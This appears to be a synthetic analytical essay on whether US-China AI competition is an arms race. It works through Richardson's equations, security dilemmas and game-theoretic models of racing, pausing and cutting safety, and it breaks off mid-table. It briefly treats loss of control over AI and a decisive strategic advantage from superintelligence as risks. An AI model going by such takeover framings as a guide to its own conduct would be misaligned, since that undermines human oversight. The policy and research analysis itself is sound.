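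Jedlička is right that the outcome is open, but resistance may fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their profits to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance has a better chance if it produces a rule that binds every competitor. Airlines could save money by flying with fewer pilots, but regulators require at least two on large passenger jets, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. Similarly, if the law makes every firm wait for human approval, no firm loses anything to its rivals by waiting.

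A country can make such rules for its own companies but not for rival states. The US and China stated in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither can force the other to comply.

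## Whether competition in AI is an arms race

Countries usually arm themselves when they can't force each other to keep promises, and one country's weapons give its neighbours a reason to buy more. Many people see the competition between the US and China over AI as this kind of arms race. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an arms race and which part of AI they mean.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

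Most countries modernise their forces all the time, so scholars need a way to tell an arms race from ordinary rearmament. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes arms races as lasting rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead them to compete for military capability. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter test in 1979, which Paul Scharre summarises in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under his test, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which may reach 20 or 25.

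An arms race can start even when no state wants to attack another. In 1978 Robert Jervis described the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose a country that fears invasion buys tanks. Its neighbour can't be sure the tanks are for defence, so it buys tanks too, and the first country then has more to fear. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that Jervis used this idea to show how states with compatible goals can still compete, or even go to war.

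According to Jervis, the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Both may be true of AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites the argument that an AI used for hacking has to find only one weakness, while the defender has to find and repair them all. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to design drugs or to plan cyberattacks.

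A security dilemma can exist without an arms race, and a state bent on conquest can start an arms race without any such dilemma.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the causes of war mathematically. His model of an arms race has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms. Fatigue, a, measures how much the burden of the first country's existing arms holds it back. Grievances, g, would make the first country arm even if its rival had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h do the same for the second country.

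Suppose both countries start with arms worth $30 billion, and grievances alone would make each add $10 billion a year. If reaction is 0.2 and fatigue is 0.4, each country's arms initially grow at a yearly rate, in billions of dollars, of

0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 + 10 = 4

Growth slows as the stocks rise and stops when each reaches $50 billion, where the sum is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. With the two coefficients swapped, so that reaction is 0.4 and fatigue is 0.2, the rate of growth starts at $16 billion a year and keeps rising.

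| Years | Arms per country, fatigue stronger | Arms per country, reaction stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 5 | $43 billion | $167 billion |
| 10 | $47 billion | $541 billion |
| 20 | $50 billion | $4,318 billion |

In general, the build-up settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if ab is smaller. Grievances don't appear in this rule. If both countries were content, with g and h at −2, each country in the second pair would still begin by adding $4 billion a year. They would disarm only if both had started below $10 billion. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

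The notes also give Richardson's figures for the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Growth was under 3 per cent in the first year, 11 per cent in the third and 21 per cent in the last. When he plotted each year's increase against total spending, the points lay close to a straight line, as his model predicts.

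But Richardson had only four data points, and other explanations fit them too. Smith notes that spending can grow exponentially because each country has a powerful arms industry, even if neither country pays any attention to the other. Most surveys of later research find little evidence of stable Richardson equations. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Similarly, American and Chinese spending on AI could both grow rapidly simply because investors in each country expect large profits, rather than in response to each other.

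Changing the model's assumptions can also change its predictions. If countries react only to the gap between their arms, the build-up always settles. Even with the coefficients from the runaway case, it would stop at $50 billion each. Richardson rejected this version as a full account because arms races do happen. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to a more elaborate version of the model. If the lag exceeds a critical length, the two countries can go through repeated cycles of fear, build-up, exhaustion and détente.

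### Three kinds of competition in AI

These definitions suggest four features to look for in an arms race. The rivals build things with a military purpose, and each side builds in response to the other. How much each side has matters relative to its rival, rather than in absolute terms. Finally, each side has a stock that it can count and compare with the other's.

| Feature | Military AI | Commercial models | Superintelligence |
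|---|---|---|---|
| Military purpose | Yes | Mostly no | Partly |
| Mutual reaction | Probably | Strong, but for business reasons | Some |
| Relative gain | Yes | For market share | Yes, if a lead lasts |
| Comparable stocks | Hard to count | Revenue, not arms | None yet |

Military AI comes closest to an arms race. A fast targeting system is useful mainly if the enemy's is slower. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the US would respond if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre fears that each side would automate more to keep up, until war moved too fast for anyone to control. He compares this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains an advantage. But targeting software is much harder to count than warships. Before the First World War, Britain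 could aim for a fleet as large as the next two combined because battleships were easy to count.

Commercial developers also respond quickly to one another, but they do it to win customers and investors. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people have projected a fight between companies onto countries. A company's market share can grow only if a rival's shrinks, but countries can all become richer by using AI.

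But the same commercial models can have military uses. Ferguson cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude with the data company Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran. The Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 2,000 targets in four days of that war. He thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway. That fear is enough to create a security dilemma, even if the developers think they are selling office software.

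Superintelligence is the hardest case because nobody has built it. Its military value might be enormous, but so might its value in medicine or industry. The closest thing to a stock that can be counted is the computing power needed to develop it. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. That seven-to-one ratio is far from the "roughly comparable" strength that Wallace required, though the two countries' models are much more closely matched.

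### AI as a general-purpose technology

Critics of the term "arms race" often start by pointing out that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed almost every industry. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Lewis observes that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

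They are right about AI as a whole, but general-purpose technologies can still transform the balance of power. Scharre himself points to the industrial revolution. In 1790, Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900, Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6 per cent. Europeans used this wealth to build military power, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A government that fears falling behind in AI may be thinking of this history rather than mistaking AI for a weapon.

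Having so many uses also makes AI harder to control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI often work exactly the same way. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking closely at a country's military and economic secrets. Because AI is not a weapon, the case for calling the competition an arms race is weaker, but the security dilemma is worse.

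### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. The White House compares AI to the space race, which the US won by landing people on the Moon, but they see no equivalent in AI. They argue that a country could win for good only by disabling its rival, for example by conquering it or destroying its ability to do AI research.

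Arms races have no finish line, so the lack of one in AI development is not a reason to reject the term "arms race". Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo, who made this point about the sporting metaphor long before the current debate about superintelligence. Britain and Germany, for example, did not stop building battleships when one of them reached a particular number. The lack of a finish line is a better objection to politicians' promises that their country will "win".

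Arbel and Tokson have a stronger argument about how long a lead can last. They think AI knowledge spreads so easily that the leader often speeds up its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

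Some technologies leak much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down. An AI lead based on chips could therefore last much longer than one based on a clever method, which is likely to be short.

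### Different goals

Kahl argues that the US and China are taking different paths. American companies lead in the most capable models and the computing power to run them. China could gain ground by spreading cheaper, slightly less advanced models around the world and by putting AI into factories and machines. He thinks Donald Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China made this outcome more likely. He expects an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, each ahead in different fields, rather than one winner.

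This is a good reason to doubt that either country will dominate everything. It doesn't rule out an arms race, because rivals can respond to each other by building different things, as in the historical contest Smith mentions between castle builders and designers of siege equipment. Kahl himself, writing with Mitre in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes at least five AI races between the US and China, including races to innovate and to bring AI into national security organisations.

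### Military spending

Scharre's main argument in 2021 was that the US was spending far too little on military AI for an arms race. He cited an estimate that it spent $5 billion on AI-related military research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can learn to use the technology.

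In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is a 242-fold increase in one year. The total defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before. This would be the largest increase since the Korean War, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

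These numbers weaken Scharre's argument, but they don't show that there is an AI arms race. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the money for the autonomous warfare group depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. The money would pay not only for AI but also for drones themselves and for supplying troops under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Even if all of it went to AI, it would be less than 4 per cent of the total request.

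Wallace's definition also requires China's military spending to surge at the same time, and each country's increase to drive the other's. An American budget request is not evidence of either. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon official who presented the request, gave a broader reason for it, saying that drone warfare is "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". Competition with China may well have influenced the request too, but any army that had watched the war in Ukraine would want more drones.

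### The argument for a decisive lead

People who do see a race usually have superintelligence in mind. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead great enough to allow "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on how this might happen. A superintelligence could cripple an enemy's command systems with cyberattacks, or improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, which, if true, would give the race a finish line.

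A lead of a few months matters more when the leader is improving faster. If AI's ability doubles every four months, a rival six months behind has a little over a third of the leader's ability. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one month, the same delay would leave the rival with one sixty-fourth. These are only illustrations, but they show why a lead that hardly matters today could matter much more later.

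Arbel and Tokson reply that rivals would speed up too once their own systems began to improve themselves. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. On this view, rivals would stay a few months behind and eventually reach the same point. But a defender of the race view could answer that the leader might need only those few months.

Nuclear weapons make that less likely. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even artificial general intelligence could plan a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its launch systems off any network. Fearon argues that even a much stronger country could not safely invade as long as some of the defender's nuclear weapons would survive.

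Still, Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if it was wrong. Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the US had the atomic bomb. He worries that China might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before falling too far behind.

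### Export controls and copying

Defenders of the race view can also point to how the two sides already behave. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a decisive advantage took hold in the Biden administration, which then tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. According to Ferguson, Anthropic said in May 2026 that American policy should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese companies have tried to copy American models. Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use these exchanges for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

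All this is certainly rivalry, but it only partly resembles an arms race. Export controls don't give the United States more of anything. In Richardson's equations, they would increase b, the burden that holds the other country back, which should make a runaway build-up less likely. But they may also increase h, that country's grievances, and give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Distillation is also ambiguous evidence of an arms race, because any company that is behind would like to copy the leader cheaply, whether or not its government feels threatened.

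### How long American leads last

Estimates of the American lead over China vary widely:

| Estimate | Lead |
|---|---|
| Asia Society, earlier gap | 12 to 14 months |
| Asia Society, recent gap | 2 to 3 months |
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months |
| Anthropic's forecast for Claude Mythos, relayed by Ferguson | 6 to 18 months |

The two lowest figures support the critics' view. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the gap shrank while the US was tightening its export controls. The figure for Mythos is a forecast of how soon others would match one model with unusual hacking skills, so it does not measure the general gap. Ferguson thinks another American company, OpenAI, may have matched Mythos almost immediately with GPT-5.5.

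Comparisons of public models can also miss part of the lead. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to a little over 50 organisations rather than releasing it publicly. If developers keep their best models private, outsiders can't measure the real gap and rivals have less to copy. The lead may therefore be short today partly because American companies still sell access to their models.

The evidence would favour the race view if the leader's advantage began to grow as AI took over more AI research, or if rivals failed for years to match a new model despite seeing what it could do. It would favour the critics if all breakthroughs, including those made by AI, kept spreading within months.

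Mutual reaction is harder to measure. ChinaTalk expects that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress, but this could happen because China felt less threatened or because its companies had less to copy. Spending could help distinguish these explanations. Chinese developers should spend less if they had been reacting to a threat that had now eased, but they might have to spend more to make the same progress if they had been relying on copying.

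### Other comparisons

The choice of comparison matters because each one leads to different expectations:

| Comparison | How it ends | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Agreement, exhaustion or war | Military spending surges on both sides for little net advantage |
| Space race | One side reaches a milestone | The loser gives up and public interest fades |
| Industrial competition | It continues, with changing leaders | Products become similar and customers benefit |
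| Electrification | The technology becomes ordinary | The gains take decades and go to those who use it best |

The space race is the poorest match for competition in AI. Everyone could see when the US had reached the Moon, and the country stopped sending people there three years later. AI has no comparable milestone, and developers keep competing after each claimed breakthrough.

Commercial AI is much more like industrial competition than an arms race. The lead often changes hands, and Arbel and Tokson observe that many customers switch between models based on price and convenience. They accept that some company may yet find a lasting advantage. But if this comparison is right, a country that falls a few months behind will lose some sales but keep its independence.

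The history of electrification suggests looking at who uses AI instead of who invents it. The Bennett School points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably because people needed other investments and useful applications first. On this view, China's push to put AI into factories could matter more than an American lead in the best models. The comparison would fail if AI could do most of the work of putting itself to use, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do.

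Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, when the countries trying to build it were already fighting. It is less clear that coming second or third made as much difference in the Cold War. The US and China are rivals but not at war, so coming second in AI may also matter less than their governments fear, unless the first superintelligence gives its owner an advantage that the bomb never did.

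## When racing is the rational choice

A state has little reason to take risks to come first if it would lose little by coming second. How much risk makes sense also depends on what its rival does, so game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can test the claim that nobody can slow down. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this claim, which it summarizes as "if we don't build it, then they will".

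### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards very powerful AI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. Whenever either state races, both payoffs also fall by the expected loss from a disaster, which is its probability times the loss it would cause each state. The expected loss is 1 to begin with, for example from a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate the logic. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

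| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| A races | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither state gains by changing only its own choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

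Now raise the chance of disaster to 30 per cent, so that its expected cost is 3, and change nothing else.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back, because 3 is better than 2, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is better than −3, so both racing remains an equilibrium. This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

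The game changes when the expected cost exceeds 2, the extra payoff a state gets from racing alone rather than joining in mutual restraint, before accounting for disasters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar condition: safe development can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence already meets this condition. In their view, anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for should also expect the race to risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, instead turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that deterrence and cooperation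 would reduce the risks.

A stag hunt still requires trust. With these payoffs and an expected disaster cost of D, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above 2/D. That is 67 per cent when D is 3 and 20 per cent when D is 10. A larger disaster makes restraint easier, but if A is certain that B will race, A should race however large D is. (Real players may choose differently, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models play a race game.)

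### Whether fast movement shows that racing pays

Katja Grace has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may not serve even the selfish interests of those who do it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she accepts that companies and states are racing, but says this only describes their behaviour. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, who are playing chess but have chosen a bad way to win.

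Grace's main image is of cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify endangering others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both uses assume that racing is in the racers' interest.

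She is right that speed alone cannot show this. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both tables, so an observer who saw two states racing could not tell which game they were in. The states might be trapped, or they might both be willing to stop if each trusted the other to stop.

The best reply is that the soldiers in one horse might sack every city. A city that left its own horse outside would then be no safer and would miss out on any treasure. The finance researcher David Tan makes this argument formally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying its AI now with waiting. Likewise, in the tables above, if B races, A gains 2 by racing too, whether the disaster's expected harm is 1 or 3.

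Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because the expected loss rises but the players don't change when they deploy. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, since they would leave the winner's prize intact. He accepts Abraham and colleagues' result for the period before a race begins, but his model starts with the race already under way.

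This result depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the follower gets almost nothing even if the leader's AI is safe. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize would make the suicide region disappear. The other is that a state adds nothing to the danger by joining a race its rival has already started. Suppose instead that each racer adds an expected loss of 3 for both states. If both race, each gets 2 − 6, or −4, whereas a state that holds back against a racing rival gets −3. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does.

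A second racer would probably add some danger, since its AI could fail when the leader's did not, and its presence could push the leader to cut corners. So Tan's argument shows that a very large shared disaster need not deter anyone from racing, but not that joining the race is rational for a state whose own project would make the disaster much more likely.

### Racing to the precipice

A developer can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. It has these parts:

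- A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
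- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both begin with a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 on average and losing is worth nothing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by about 0.008. But its AI is also 0.01 more likely to fail in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts safety, and its rival does the same.

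The teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would bring a gain of 0.005 and an equal loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.4 if both had stayed at 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team responds sensibly to the other and both end up worse off.

For teams that know nobody's capability, the general solution is

s = μ / (en)

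with a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because n is in the denominator. A team bears the cost of lower safety only when it would have won anyway, which happens a fifth of the time with five teams instead of half the time. But a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as before. Five teams therefore keep cutting until safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

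What the teams know also matters. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. When teams know one another's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, meaning that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, its rival would drop nearly all precautions to overtake it. So the leader chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1,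 it could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

In the last row, where there is less enmity, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10. The risk then falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to gamble.

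These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ for AI. The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety research makes AI more useful. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which makes a tiny advantage more valuable than it would be in real research. But the reason for cutting corners doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a team that cuts safety gets the whole benefit of moving ahead, while everyone would suffer from a disaster.

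### When a moratorium serves each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing work on it. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Each state has three possible outcomes. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is a loss of C for both states, and C can be much larger than the value of winning. The winner's superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused.

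The outcome also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on technological uncertainty, σ, which gives the weaker state a chance of winning. In their main example, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the states are equally capable and one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

If both states pause, each wins safely half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Breaking the pause gives the same expected payoff when C is about 1.59, so above this threshold neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. For a state to pause while its rival races, C has to be above 8.86. This threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone wins only 18 per cent of the time, so it gives up most of its chance of winning and prevents only a few of the catastrophes its rival might cause.

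Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds": both race (Preemption), either both race or both pause (Trust), only the leader pauses (Subversion), or both pause (Safe Harmony). Their formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
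| 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 88% | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A clear leader has less reason to race, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will pause only at a higher value of C. When the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. If C is above 3.56, the laggard would pause too. For two equal states, pausing doesn't become the only stable outcome until C reaches 8.86.

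The thresholds fall if winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. For equal states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

All of these thresholds are low if a catastrophe means human extinction. Most people would surely say that the gap between losing and extinction is more than nine times the gap between winning and losing. If a government agreed and accepted the 15 per cent risk estimate, the model implies that it should pause even if an equally capable rival did not.

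But the model makes pausing unusually attractive because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, with no risk. This is closer to extremely careful development than to what most people mean by a moratorium. In practice, years of safety work might still leave some risk, or the pause might last so long that neither state wins the prize. Either would make the benefits of pausing less certain.

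The 15 per cent risk is also a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more. The surveys are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't measure how much danger racing adds. If racing gave the same head start with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold for a stable joint pause would rise from 1.59 to 6.77. At 1 per cent, it would be about 38.

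The states also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states could switch from pausing to racing as they got closer to superintelligence, and that the loser might later build its own. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although leaders facing an election may care more about the next few years than about their country's long-term interests. The states can only race or pause, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models pacing.

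States will act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but not that any government thinks C is above the threshold. By late 2026, senior figures in both Washington and Beijing had rejected calls to slow down.

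### The same rivalry without a disaster

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come to the opposite conclusion. They treat the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states cut safety to the lowest workable level. A state's security in their model is

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, is any number above zero. Safety work slows the growth of capability. A state that does more of it therefore becomes less secure, whatever its rival does.

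This follows because the formula has no term for a disaster. Catalini and colleagues explain that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a future one. Some governments may well think this way. But the formula assumes this ranking, so the game can't show that governments are right to ignore misalignment.

By the states' own measure, the formula doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma either. Suppose ψ is 0.5 and both states have a capability of 10. Each has a security of 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If both slow down and reach only 8, each has a security of 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4, so both are better off racing. They would prefer to slow down together only if ψ were above 1, which means that a gain by the rival hurts more than an equal gain of their own helps. The broader argument of Catalini and colleagues, that competition leads to too little checking of AI, can still hold,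 but it needs to include the harm that unsafe AI would do.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what states care about. If a government cares only about relative power, it will race in both models. If it also cares enough about avoiding a shared catastrophe, mutual restraint can serve its interests.

### Laggards and what rivals know

In the moratorium model, the laggard often spoils a pause. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard may gamble on the risky technology while still behind if hostility between the rivals is high and it is fairly capable. It does not use the technology before catching up if hostility is moderate or it is very weak.

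In this model, players can wait while they gradually learn to use the technology more safely, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up, and two people running side by side can each hope to win honestly. The runner who is only somewhat behind has the strongest reason to take a shortcut. So when hostility is high, a disaster can become less likely if a capable laggard catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams have no time to wait and learn, and close races are the dangerous ones if everyone knows everyone's capability.

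Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one low-hostility example, both sides use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above that, the laggard can hold off, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total risk, because both sides would start using a version they had previously avoided. A larger reduction would still help. Stafford and colleagues always consider the safest equilibrium available, so real rivals could do worse.

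*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also examines what rivals know. In its model, a state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader is certain to win. A race is "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

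When states learn a rival's capability, those that discover a wide gap can relax, while those that discover a narrow one cut back on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing both sides' capabilities becomes riskier than knowing only one's own at about the point where a state with a lead of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.44, wins 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, knowing a rival's capability makes a disaster less likely.

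Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US could not check, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. With better information, it might have built fewer. But accurate information set off the space race, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the US what the Soviet Union could do. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it. The two races also involved the same rivals at the same time, which makes it hard to know how much information mattered.

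If AI leads keep disappearing within months, the race is probably not very decisive, and openness about progress should help more than it hurts. This could change if self-improving AI turned a small lead into a large one.

### Four numbers that decide the answer

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the disaster and the prize.

| Model | Chance of disaster | Who suffers | What the loser gets if the winner's AI is safe |
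|---|---|---|---|
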